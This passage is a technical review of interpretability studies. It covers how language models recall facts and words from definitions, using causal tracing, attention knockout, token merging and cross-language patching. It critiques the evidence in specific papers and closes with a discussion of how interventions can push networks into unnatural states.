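Geva and colleagues applied it to about 1,200 facts in each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, such as "Beats Music is owned by Apple", where "Apple" is the answer to predict. They blocked attention from the answer position in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject tokens lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, and the largest drops came in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation ("is owned by"), lowered it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. The relation tokens still had their effect in earlier layers than the subject tokens when the relation came first in the sentence.

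The paper describes factual recall in three steps. Early MLPs first add many properties of the subject to the state at the subject's last token. Information about the relation then moves to the answer position. Finally, attention there extracts the property that fits the relation.

To test the first step, Geva and colleagues converted the state at the last subject token into scores for the whole vocabulary, as the model does with its final state. For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring tokens at layer 40 included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Setting the early MLP outputs at that position to zero, ten layers at a time, reduced this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. The exact size of the 88% reduction is uncertain because setting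 outputs to zero can disrupt the model more than the loss of their information alone would, as the comparison of replacement values showed. The conversion to vocabulary scores is also approximate, especially in early layers.

For the last step, they converted the outputs of attention and MLPs at the answer position in the same way. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention output had the model's answer as its top token for 68.2% of the facts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the attention figure to 30.2%. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state before attention extracted it, so attention did more than copy the top candidate.

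Information from a word can also reach a later position despite a block. If we stop the colon from attending to "boundary" in layers 10 to 14, the colon may already have received that information in layer 6, or it may get it from "surface" in layer 12. Blocking more layers makes the first case less likely. Preventing the second requires blocking other connections too, which matters more for a definition with several content words than for a short name.

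### Early attention in newer models

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They traced 100 correctly completed facts per model and focused on the last subject token. In most of the GPT and LLaMA models, the strong early effects came from MLPs. In the Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention outputs also had strong effects, and the paper concludes that attention contributes more than MLPs to factual recall in these models.

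Their severed-path results don't support this ranking. For four models, they severed the layers with the most concentrated effects and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared:

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

Choe and colleagues suggest that information takes another route when one attention layer is cut off. They turned to a stronger intervention, setting five consecutive attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in clean runs. They counted how many of the model's top 50 predictions were close in meaning to words that occur with the subject in Wikipedia. Blocking early attention in the Qwen models reduced this number substantially.

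This shows that the models depend on early attention, but not that the facts are stored there. If attention has to combine the pieces of a name before an MLP can recognise it, blocking attention will damage recall wherever the facts are stored. The severed-path test would still show a small effect for attention, for the reason given above. Both results therefore fit the explanation proposed for GPT-J, in which attention assembles the name and MLPs recall its properties. The score also measures whether the predictions are related to the subject, so it might change little even if the model lost the correct answer.

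The contrast between model families has exceptions too. GPT-2 Large has a strong early attention effect in its restoration map, and LLaMA-3.2-3B is sensitive to blocking early attention. One DeepSeek model built on Qwen gave inconsistent results. In a separate set of traces, Park and Jo found that MLPs made the main early contribution in Qwen2.5-7B, with attention second. There is good evidence that early attention has a larger role in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL, but weak evidence that it replaces the MLPs.

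### Multilingual models

Not all left-to-right models have an early MLP site at the last subject token, even when they recall the same kind of fact. Fierro and colleagues traced facts in English and up to ten other languages, using XGLM and EuroLLM, which predict text from left to right, and mT5, which processes the input with an encoder and then writes the answer with a decoder. EuroLLM had the early site, and in mT5 the site extended through all the encoder layers. The 7.5-billion-parameter XGLM had no early site in any language tested, including English.

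At the late site, both MLPs and attention had strong effects in all three models. A clean MLP output at the answer position could be passing on what attention had already extracted, so the researchers also counted the cases where an MLP output had the answer as its top token before any attention output did. This happened in most languages in XGLM and EuroLLM, though attention dominated in English. In mT5, the attention from the decoder to the encoder did most of the extraction.

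The order of the steps also varied. Information about the subject reached the answer position in the later layers, as in GPT-2 XL, but the other tokens mattered both before and after that. In another experiment, the researchers copied the last token's state from a prompt in one language into one in another language. They found that this state first encodes which relation the prompt asks about and, in the left-to-right models, only later the language of the answer. The model then applies both to the subject in the prompt.

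In a definition, the phrase "is often referred to as:" has the same function as the relation. An ordinary restoration map cannot show when the model processes this phrase, because the phrase is the same in both runs. Blocking attention to the phrase would show this.

### Models that attend in both directions

Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. Each position can attend to the text on both sides, so the first word of a name or definition can take in information from the last. If the early site appears at the last subject token only because attention is one-way, it might not appear there in these models.

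In June 2026, Park and Jo compared the diffusion models LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B with the left-to-right models LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They started from 1,209 facts and kept those that each model completed correctly with a single token. For the diffusion models, they added eight masked tokens to the prompt and measured the answer's probability at the first one, in a single pass. All four models had an early MLP site at the last subject token and a late site dominated by attention. LLaDA is the more informative case because its developers trained it from scratch, while Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5 and may have kept Qwen2.5's way of recalling facts.

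The early site was weaker in the diffusion models. The table gives the peak normalised recovery at the last subject token, with each model's facts divided into thirds by the answer's probability in the clean run.

| Model | Lowest third | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 72.6% | 65.4% | 85.9% |
| LLaDA-8B | 17.7% | 16.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 68.9% | 77.0% |
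| Dream-7B | 33.6% | 34.1% | 52.6% |

The models differ in confidence, so the thirds cover different ranges of probabilities. Park and Jo therefore also compared facts with similar clean probabilities. LLaDA's peak was still 18% to 57% as high as LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen's.

Park and Jo conclude that recall in the diffusion models is spread over more layers and positions. Two-way attention could also explain some of the difference. After a restoration, later layers can bring corrupted information back to the last subject token from both sides, but in a left-to-right model it can come only from earlier tokens. The site's location is better supported than the explanation for its height. When Park and Jo set ten MLP outputs at a time to zero in clean runs, ranking the layers by damage gave nearly the same order as ranking them by restoration, with correlations of 0.95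 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream.

### Answers in the supplied text

The same methods give different results when a model can copy the answer from a text. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, studied ATLAS, a model that receives a retrieved passage along with each question. They used questions that ATLAS could also answer without the passage, such as "What is the capital of Sweden?" Given the passage "In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Sweden", the model answered "Milan" with probability 0.95. When they changed "Sweden" to "Italy" in the passage, it answered "Stockholm" with probability 0.64.

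To trace copying, they put states from the run with the false answer into the run with the true one, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the false answer. For MLP and attention outputs, they used windows of six layers. The effects were concentrated at the answer's own tokens in the passage and were close to zero elsewhere. The two passages differ only at those tokens, so the effect at the input has to be there. The encoder could have moved the information to other positions in later layers, but the map shows that most of it stayed at the answer's tokens. Severing the MLPs, particularly in the middle layers, greatly weakened the effect.

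In a second experiment, Farahani and Johansson kept the false answer in the passage and corrupted the words for the subject or the relation. In the early layers, the main effect came from restoring those words, and in later layers it shifted to the answer's tokens. They interpret this as a check on whether the passage is relevant, followed by copying. They caution that ATLAS learned to use retrieved passages during training, so models without this training may work differently.

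The model also has to work out its answer from a definition, but a definition doesn't contain the target word, so it can't produce the strong effect seen at the answer's own tokens. The effects of its words might be more like those of the subject and relation words, because these affect the answer without being part of it.

### From names to definitions

Once the model has assembled a familiar name such as "Space Needle", its MLPs can use the name to look up and add stored facts about the building. With a less familiar phrase such as "the boundary of a surface", the model first has to work out what the words mean together. It also has to get from properties to a name, which is the reverse of the "Space Needle" case.

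The model could do this in at least two ways. It might combine "boundary" and "surface" at the position of "surface", where an MLP might then recall "edge". This would produce an early site like the one for names. Alternatively, MLPs could add related words at each position separately, such as "edge", "border" and "limit" at "boundary", and "top", "plane" and "edge" at "surface". Attention at the answer position would then collect both sets, and the model would output "edge" because it is in both. In that case, no single position before the colon would contain the answer the way the end of a name does in GPT-2 XL.

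The two possibilities lead to different predictions:

| Intervention | Combines first, then recalls | Recalls first, then combines |
|---|---|---|
| restore a middle-layer state at "surface" | large recovery | little recovery if "boundary" is also needed |
| block attention from "surface" to "boundary" | large loss | little loss |
| block attention from the colon to "boundary" | little loss | large loss |

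The model could also combine the definition's words at a token in the prompt phrase, such as "referred". Blocking attention from the colon to the definition would then have little effect, because the colon could still get the information from "referred". To test for this, the experimenter would have to block attention from the whole phrase to the definition and compare the result with blocking it from the colon alone.

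We can expect the late site found with names, where attention has strong effects, to appear with definitions in any left-to-right model, because attention is the only route from the definition to the answer position. The early site is much less certain, since some names don't produce it at their last token and XGLM lacks it altogether. Attention also has more to do in a definition before recall can begin, because it has to connect separate words and not just the pieces of a name. A severed-path test on definitions could easily understate this contribution, so it should be paired with attention knockout. If an MLP window at the last content word has a strong effect, the experimenter still has to find out whether those MLPs recalled the target word or only responded to words that attention had already combined.

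## What restoration has shown on dictionary definitions

In a 2024 study, Aljaafari and colleagues traced WordNet definitions in two 6-billion-parameter models from 2021 and 2022 to find which words and layers lead a model to the target word. No one appears to have published a replication on a newer model, though the same group has since tested newer models on the same task with a different method.

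### The WordNet experiments

The English data consist of 8,348 definitions, each paired with a target word. Every target is a single token containing only letters, and no definition has more than 25 words. The team used 80% of the pairs for training and kept the rest, about 1,670, for testing. They also labelled the words of each definition with semantic roles, such as category term or distinguishing quality.

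The English model was GPT-J, which has 28 layers. The team trained it for the reverse dictionary task with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them:

adapted weights = W + (α/r) · BA

Here W is an original weight matrix, B and A are two narrow matrices that training adjusts, and r is their shared inner dimension (64 for the English model). The constant α, set to 32, scales the correction.

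The researchers compared several prompts, including direct requests, questions and unfinished sentences, some of which gave the defined term's part of speech. They found that simple prompts worked best and chose to put "is often referred to as:" after the definition.

In the corrupted run, the researchers added noise of the usual strength to the definition, then restored either one hidden state or a window of ten MLP or attention outputs. They traced only definitions that the trained model answered correctly. The English results cover 818 of these, about half of the test set.

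These choices limit how far the results generalise. The targets are mostly common words, and the sample leaves out every definition that the model failed on. The training may also have changed the traces. In ten passes through the training data, GPT-J processed about 67,000 definitions followed by the same prompt phrase, so it may collect information at the phrase's tokens more than it did before this training. The study reports no traces of the original GPT-J for comparison.

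### Layers with strong effects

For each definition, Aljaafari and colleagues ranked the cells of the restoration map and recorded where the top ten and top fifty were. The definition "the boundary of a surface is often referred to as:" has 11 tokens, so its map has 11 × 28 = 308 cells, and the top ten are the strongest 3%.

The top MLP cells were concentrated in two groups of layers. Layers 17, 18 and 19 contained 15%, 17% and 16% of them, and layers 0, 3 and 4 contained about 12% each. The team concludes that early MLPs process individual words and that later ones combine them into more complex concepts.

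Each layer number stands for a window of ten layers. Any two of the windows at layers 17, 18 and 19 share at least eight layers, so their results probably reflect the same effect. The early windows overlap too. The data therefore support two broad regions, one in the first third of the network and one from the middle upwards. The early region is consistent with the factual traces of GPT-J, in which freezing the MLPs greatly reduced the effects of states up to layer 8.

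Most of the top attention cells were in layers 16 (22%), 17 (20%) and 18 (19%). About 99% of the top ten attention cells were at the answer position. More than 85% of the top ten hidden states were in layer 21 or above, and again nearly all were in the prompt phrase.

We learn very little from the result for hidden states, because restoring a late state at the answer position brings back the prediction by construction. Attention at that position also has to matter in any such model. The range of layers is informative, though. The strongest windows are centred about 60% of the way through GPT-J, close to the 67% that Meng and colleagues found for facts in GPT-2 XL. So the late attention site found with names also appears with definitions.

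### The shares of each role

The table shows how often each kind of token appeared among the strongest cells. A dash means that the paper gives no figure.

| Restored states | Cells counted | Prompt phrase | Distinguishing quality | Distinguishing event | Category term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ten MLP outputs | top 10 | 70% | 11% | – | 8% |
| ten MLP outputs | top 50 | 49% | 31% | 7% | 6% |
| ten attention outputs | top 10 | 98% | – | – | – |
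| ten attention outputs | top 50 | 54% | 34% | 7% | – |
| one hidden state | top 10 | 99% | – | – | – |
| one hidden state | top 50 | 51% | 32% | 7% | – |

Aljaafari and colleagues interpret the MLP figures as a sign that the model identifies the features that distinguish a concept from others. But a role with more tokens has more cells, so it would have a larger share even if every cell were equally likely to rank highly. They describe no correction for this.

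The prompt phrase has six tokens. In the prompt for "edge", that is 55% of the 11 tokens, which is more than the phrase's average share of the top fifty MLP cells, 49%. In a longer prompt, 49% could be well above chance. To compare the roles fairly, we can divide each role's share of the top cells by its share of the tokens. The next table does this for an invented average prompt of 16 tokens: six in the prompt phrase, six for distinguishing qualities, one for the category term and three for everything else. Chance would give a value of 1.

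| Role | Share of tokens | Top 10 MLP cells, relative to chance | Top 50 MLP cells, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| prompt phrase | 37.5% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| distinguishing quality | 37.5% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| category term | 6.25% | 1.3 | 1.0 |

With these token counts, category terms matter more per token than distinguishing qualities, which reverses the order of the raw shares. But the real counts may differ. Category terms matter more per token in the top ten if distinguishing qualities have more than about 1.4 times as many tokens, and in the top fifty only if they have more than 5 times as many. The published shares therefore don't show which kind of word GPT-J relies on more.

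The rise in the distinguishing terms' share between the top ten and the top fifty is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each token has only 28 cells, one per layer, so the answer position can fill at most 28 of the top fifty, or 56%. The prompt phrase's shares for attention and hidden states, 54% and 51%, are close to this limit. They would be about the same if the answer position filled nearly all the cells it could and the definition's words filled most of the rest, however small the effects of those words.

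The paper also gives the last token a 78% share of the top fifty attention cells. This is above the limit for one token and above the 54% given for the whole prompt phrase, so it is either an error or a different measure. It may be the proportion of definitions in which the last token appears among the top fifty cells, but the paper doesn't explain it.

The early MLP cells, in layers 0, 3 and 4, make up about 36% of the top ten, but only about 30% of the top ten are outside the prompt phrase. At least some of the strong early effects must therefore be at words in the prompt phrase, like "is" and "referred". This makes it harder to argue that the early cells are where the model looks up the definition's words.

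### "Edge" and definitions without a close synonym

Single maps give clearer evidence about words than the shares do. In the MLP map for "edge", the highest value for a word in the definition is at "boundary", the category term. Restoring the MLP outputs there brings the model closer to recalling "edge", even with noise still on the rest of the definition. The states at "boundary" contain nothing about "surface", which comes later, so the effect must come from "the boundary" alone.

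This supports the simplest explanation, that "boundary" is close enough to a synonym of "edge" to lead the model to it. The map doesn't show how much of the answer "boundary" recovers, because its values are scaled to run from 0 to 1. A restoration map also can't show whether the model would still find "edge" if only "boundary" were corrupted.

Aljaafari and colleagues attribute the effect of "boundary" to its specificity, calling it the most specific token in the definition. They don't describe a measure of specificity, so readers can't check whether more specific words generally have stronger effects. One way to test this would be to rank the words in each of the 818 definitions by how probable the defined term (here "edge") is after each word alone, before looking at the map, and then compare that ranking with the ranking by restoration effect.

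Other definitions contain no word close in meaning to the target, and for these the strong MLP effects appear at the last tokens of the prompt, in higher layers. The paper uses "Basis Concepts" for concepts the model takes directly from words like "boundary", and "Emergent Concepts" for those it builds by combining several words.

The maps may instead show this difference because the model needs several words together. Restoring one word at a time would then leave the definition's part of the map almost blank, even if the early MLPs contribute. The late effects at the answer position would remain, and scaling the map would make them look strong. Restoring the early MLP outputs at all of these words together would distinguish the two explanations. A large recovery would mean that the early MLPs contribute to these definitions too.

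The paper also compares two definitions of the same ambiguous word. The definition with words closely linked to the target had important hidden states at some of those words, while the other had important hidden states only at the last token. This result also fits both explanations.

### Averaged maps and layer bands

Aljaafari and colleagues also averaged the maps to find general trends. They took about 80% of the data, choosing inputs of similar length, and added zeros to the shorter ones. They computed a mean and a median map for each type of state.

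Padding the maps with zeros makes them the same size but doesn't line up their words. Suppose one prompt has 15 tokens and another has 16. If the zeros go at the end, the first prompt's colon is averaged with "as" in the second, and the second prompt's colon is averaged with a zero. If the zeros go at the beginning, the colons line up but the first words of the definitions don't. Either way, a row in the middle of the map mixes category terms with adjectives and prepositions, so the averaged maps can show trends over layers but not which words matter.

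Their percentages also rest on few cells. A mean map is a single map, so "80% of the top ten" means eight cells, and neighbouring windows share nine of their ten layers. The MLP results depend on the type of average:

| Averaged MLP map | Higher layers | Lower layers |
|---|---|---|
| median, top 10 | 15–22 (70%) | 6–7 (30%) |
| mean, top 10 | 17–21 (80%) | 13–14 (20%) |
| median, top 50 | 15–24 (40%) | 0–7 (50%) |
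| mean, top 50 | 17–24 (56%) | 11–12 (22%) |

The higher group appears in every row, but the lower group's position varies between rows. The paper calls layers 13 and 14 early, although they are in the middle of a 28-layer model. The early group from the individual maps therefore appears in the median maps but not in the mean maps.

For hidden states, the paper's bands overlap. In the mean map, the higher band runs from layer 15 to layer 27 and holds 54% of the top fifty, the middle band runs from layer 17 to layer 24 and holds 36%, and the lower band runs from layer 16 to layer 18 and holds 10%. The middle and lower bands lie inside the higher one, yet the percentages add up to 100, so at least some of the ranges must be wrong. This part of the result is unusable until someone recomputes it from the data.

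The paper found similar layer patterns for nouns and verbs, and no relation between the length of a definition and the layers involved. It concludes from the first result that the model works at an abstract level beyond grammatical categories. But most of the top cells in every group are at the answer position, so histograms of their layers would look alike even if the model used the definition's words differently from group to group. The cells are also ranked within each map, so the histograms can't show whether a single word recovers less of the answer in a long definition than in a short one.

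### Reworded definitions

Aljaafari and colleagues used ChatGPT to write five paraphrases of each test definition. The model being studied answered about 42% of the paraphrases correctly, and the researchers compared the maps for these with the maps for the original definitions. The paper's description suggests that the paraphrases cover the whole test set, in which case 42% is not far below the roughly 49% for the original definitions. If they cover only the 818 definitions that the model had answered correctly, rewording made it fail more than half the time.

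In one example, the paraphrases expressed the same idea with "isolated", "solitary" and "without company". In each, the strong MLP effects were at the first word or phrase with this meaning. This is some of the best evidence in the study that the MLP effects follow meaning, because the relevant words changed while the target stayed the same. But the evidence is limited to paraphrases that worked, and the paper gives no numerical measure of how similar the maps are.

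The attention maps also looked alike across paraphrases, which the paper takes as evidence that attention captures general meaning regardless of wording. But nearly all of the strongest attention cells are at the answer position for every definition, so two unrelated definitions might produce equally similar maps. Comparing paraphrases with unrelated definitions of the same length would show how much of the similarity comes from meaning.

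### The Spanish results

For Spanish, the team used BERTIN GPT-J-6B and 7,815 pairs, 30% for training and 70% for testing. MLP effects were strong in early layers, especially towards the end of the definition, and extended over slightly more layers than in English. Attention and hidden states again had their strongest effects at the last token, in the upper layers. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that the processing is language-agnostic, working the same way in both languages.

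The two models are not independent. BERTIN's developers made it by training GPT-J further on Spanish text, so it could have kept GPT-J's way of recalling words. The two sets of definitions also overlap in content, because when a word had no definition in the Spanish WordNet, the team translated the English one with software and checked the result by translating it back.

Some of the Spanish targets may also not be single tokens. The paper states the single-token rule only for the English data, and BERTIN uses the same tokenizer as GPT-2, which splits many Spanish words into several tokens. If a target has several tokens, its trace may reflect only the first.

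The Spanish maps show that further training on another language did not change the overall pattern, but they are weak evidence that two models trained separately on English and Spanish would recall words in the same way.

The paper's short list of limitations covers the small set of models, the restriction to single-token answers and sentence-level meaning, and the use of tracing alone. The researchers also studied MLPs, attention and hidden states separately, without testing how they affect one another, and treated each layer's attention as a whole instead of examining individual heads. The list omits the effects of the extra training, the selection of correct answers and the number of tokens in each role, all of which bear directly on the main conclusions.

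### Merging tokens in newer models

*Interpreting token compositionality in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2024) returned to the reverse dictionary task with models from the GPT-2, Gemma, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 8 billion parameters. It merges the states of several tokens into one and measures how many correct answers the model loses, rather than corrupting and restoring activations. The conference version, *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026), uses the same method and adds control experiments and a fourth way of merging tokens.

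The method is called constituent-aware pooling. If a tokenizer splits "sandpiper" into "sand" and "piper", the experimenter replaces the two states at a chosen layer with a single vector and lets the model continue with the shorter sequence. A sequence of K tokens then has length

G = K − Σ (eᵢ − sᵢ)

where sᵢ and eᵢ are the first and last positions of each merged unit. The new vector can be the sum, the mean or the maximum of the old ones, or just the state at the last token. A second version of the test merges whole phrases, which a parser identifies.

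The researchers reasoned that merging a word's pieces should do little harm once the model has combined them into a unit. They tested only definitions that the model had answered correctly before the merge, so accuracy starts at 100%. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the original models, without extra training, lost after the merge. The columns give the layer's depth in the network.

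| Model | Merged vector | 1% | 25% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | mean | 9.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 Large | last token | 23.1 | 19.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | mean | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | last token | 14.9 | 17.9 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-2B | mean | 23.5 | 16.2 | 31.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemma-2B | last token | 98.5 | 88.5 | 62.7 | 8.3 |
| Llama3-8B | mean | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
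| Llama3-8B | last token | 100.0 | 94.6 | 60.4 | 8.4 |

Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models combine tokens into units across the network, not in any particular layer. They also argue against treating the last token as a summary of what comes before it, citing losses of more than 90% in early layers "across models". In their results, only Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B lose that much. GPT-2 Large and Qwen2.5-3B never lose more than 23.1 points.

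The large losses are hard to reconcile with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that Llama2-7B assembles a word at its last token in the early and middle layers. Part of the explanation may be that the procedure deleted the special marker that the Llama and Gemma tokenizers normally put at the start of a text. Models often give this marker a lot of attention, and keeping only the last token would have deleted it if the procedure merged it with the first word. Merging removed 9% to 10% of the positions in the Gemma and Llama models but only 3% in GPT-2 and Qwen, which fits this explanation. This is still a guess, since the paper doesn't report a test with the marker left unmerged.

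A loss after merging also doesn't show that the model has failed to combine the words. Suppose the state at "horse" already represents "mare" and the state at "female" still represents only "female". Their mean could work less well than the state at "horse" alone. Later layers may also need both positions even after the words have been combined at one of them. The test shows whether the model can do without the separate states, which is a stricter requirement than having a combined one.

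One control gives some evidence for word-like units. In models trained for the task, the researchers compared merging the pieces of a word with merging tokens at random, a quarter of the way through the network. The table shows the remaining accuracy, averaged over the four merging methods.

| Model | Pieces of a word | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 67.4% | 23.8% |
| Llama3-3B | 68.9% | 39.0% |
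| GPT-2 Large | 92.3% | 37.0% |

The paper uses this result to argue that the losses depend on linguistic structure and are not merely a reaction to unusual states. It also shows that the pieces of a word are more interchangeable than random tokens, as we would expect if the model treats them partly as a unit.

Another control gave the merged vector the same magnitude as the originals. This changed the results by less than three percentage points in most conditions, so vector magnitude explains little of the damage. Copying the merged vector back to every position it came from, which keeps the sequence at its full length, was far more harmful, and accuracy in Llama3-3B fell to 3.0% at a quarter of the model's depth.

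The evidence that larger models are more fragile is mixed. At a quarter of the depth, Qwen2.5-3B lost more than Qwen2.5-1.5B (13.6 against 10.0 points), but the paper reports that Llama3-3B was more vulnerable than Llama3-8B. Differences between model families, such as between GPT-2 Large and Gemma-2B, could come from the tokenizer or the training data as easily as from size.

To explain the losses, Aljaafari and colleagues propose that training encourages models to delay combining tokens. Merging two states loses little if they contain much the same information, but tokenizers reduce the overlap between neighbouring tokens, so merging early destroys information that the model would have integrated later. If so, the damage should shrink with depth. It does in most rows of the table, but with the mean vector, Gemma-2B lost almost twice as much at 75% of the depth as at 25%. The paper infers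 the flow of information from these losses and doesn't measure it separately.

The sample is again selective. Llama3-8B answered 25% of its 14,991 test definitions correctly before any merging, and Qwen2.5-3B answered 13%. The prompt, "is called a", may have lowered these figures, because it fits nouns that begin with a consonant, such as "mare", but not nouns that begin with a vowel, such as "edge", or verbs or most adjectives.

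The pooling results add to the evidence that definition recall depends on many positions across many layers. They don't show which words in the definition are important, so they can't replace a restoration map for newer models.

### Moving concepts between languages

A better test of whether models represent concepts independently of language comes from translation. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, patched states between translation prompts in Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model. Each prompt gave five example translations and then a new word. One prompt asked for "book" from German into Italian, and the other for "lemon" from French into Chinese. The researchers copied the state at the last token of the "book" prompt into the same place in the "lemon" prompt, one layer at a time, for 200 such pairs:

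| Layer of the copied state | Usual answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

At layers 12 to 16, the copied state specifies Italian, but the model still gets the concept, "lemon", from the prompt. By layer 17, the state contains the concept too. Because neither run is corrupted and the answer's language and concept can change separately, this design shows more than whether a correct answer comes back. The team scored answers by adding up the probabilities of the first tokens of all listed translations, which avoids penalising the model for choosing a synonym.

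Whether the output language appears early or late may depend on the task. In Fierro and colleagues' study of multilingual facts, it appeared late in the left-to-right models, and Dumas and colleagues note that they found the opposite. The difference could arise because the examples in a translation prompt establish the output language before the new word appears.

In a second experiment, they copied the states at the last token of the word to be translated, at every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model gave "book" in Chinese, so the copying had changed the concept but not the output language.

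This could still mean that the model translates from a German version of "book" directly into Chinese. To test this, they averaged the states for "book" from five prompts with different input languages. If each state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, then

average state = concept + average of the language parts

and the concept survives. If the two are inseparable, the average should be a confusing mixture. In fact, the average state made the correct Chinese word more probable than a state from a single language did. Averaging over different example translations within one language pair didn't have this benefit. The improvement from averaging across languages also appeared in the other models they tested, including Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B.

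This is stronger evidence for shared concepts than the similarity between the English and Spanish maps, because the researchers changed the concept and observed the effect in another language. The shared part could still be closer to English than to other languages. Llama 2's training data were mostly English, and earlier work cited in the paper found that the model's intermediate states decode to English words before the output language appears.

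All of these states come from one model, so they could match simply because the languages share its weights. *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* avoids shared weights by putting states from a model of one language into a model of another, without training a mapping between them. The states moved the second model's predictions towards the expected meaning, most strongly in early and intermediate layers. The paper describes the representations as partially compatible, a more cautious claim than calling them language-agnostic.

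Dumas and colleagues also used definitions, but they had Llama 2 7B go from word to definition, the opposite of the reverse dictionary task. They averaged a word's states from prompts in several languages and put the average in place of another word's state in a definition prompt. The resulting definitions were as good as those from ordinary prompting, or slightly better, on an automatic measure of similarity to dictionary definitions. The state at the end of a word therefore contains enough information for the model to describe the concept.

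They acknowledge that they tested only very simple concepts. The definition experiment used 200 words for things that can be pictured, and all the states came from the words themselves, not from definitions. But the method could test definitions directly. The experimenter would replace the states at "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt with the states at "horse" in "a female horse". If the model then wrote the Chinese word for "mare", the position of "horse" would already hold the target concept. If it wrote the word for "horse", the model would still have to combine "female" and "horse" further on, perhaps at the answer position.

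## When restoration misleads, and the tests that expose it

Better counting would fix some weaknesses of the WordNet study, such as the unequal number of tokens in each role. Other problems would remain, because a restored run puts the network into a condition that ordinary text never produces. The model may then produce "edge" through a computation it doesn't normally use. In a removal test, later layers may also hide the loss of a part that normally matters.

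### Compensation for damage

When an experimenter removes part of a network, whole layers can compensate, as well as backup attention heads. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) shows this for factual recall. The researchers measured how much each layer directly added to the logit of the model's leading answer, before and after they replaced the output of one attention layer. Another layer made up for part of the loss. They also found that late MLPs push that logit down. Both effects appeared even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so could encourage backups.

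Suppose an attention layer adds 2.0 to the logit of "edge". When we remove its output, a later attention layer raises its contribution from 0.5 to 1.4, and a late MLP subtracts 0.4 instead of 0.8. The logit falls by 2.0 − 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.7, so the removal test detects about a third of what the layer contributes in the clean run.

Comparing the later layers' direct contributions in the two runs reveals the compensation. Freezing those layers at their clean values would prevent it, but would also stop them from using the removed output as they normally do. The loss would then measure only the removed layer's direct contribution.

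A restoration test is less vulnerable to backups because it measures what a state can bring back. The test can still understate an effect if a late MLP subtracts more from "edge" as "edge" becomes the leading answer.

When we are testing a word, we can often avoid the problem by editing the text. If the model still answers "edge" after we replace "boundary" with an unrelated word, it can recall the target from the rest of the definition. This test doesn't damage any part of the network, so the result needs no correction. However, it shows only that the model doesn't need "boundary", and the model may still use the word when it is present.

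### Clean states in corrupted surroundings

If we restore "boundary" while "surface" is still noisy, the later layers receive a combination of states that no text would produce. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examine what can happen when an intervention moves a network's internal states outside their natural range, which they call divergence.

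Some divergence has no consequences. For example, if the next step multiplies a state h by a matrix W, adding a change v for which Wv = 0 makes no difference, because W(h + v) = Wh. Divergence is harmful, or "pernicious", if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention.

Grant and colleagues construct a small network to show this. It assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active, and to class B otherwise. The third unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative. The natural inputs are:

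| Class | Inputs | Value of h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 and 0 |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) | −1 and −2 |

The third unit is therefore never active on natural inputs. To turn a B input into an A input, the experimenter adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which sets the third unit to 0.5 and the other two to zero. The network now answers A, as the experimenter expected, but only because of the third unit, which no natural A input activates.

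Ordinary restoration replaces a whole hidden state, so the vector at that position comes from a real run and only its surroundings are unnatural. Restoring only an MLP output also makes the vector itself a mixture, because it adds a clean output to a corrupted sum. This mixture can fall outside the natural range even if both parts are normal. In Grant and colleagues' geometric example, the natural states fill a circle of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41 times as far from the centre as the farthest natural state.

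One might therefore measure how far a patched state lies from natural ones and discard the distant cases. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this in September 2026 by planting hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit had the output

a(x) = max(0, u · x − b)

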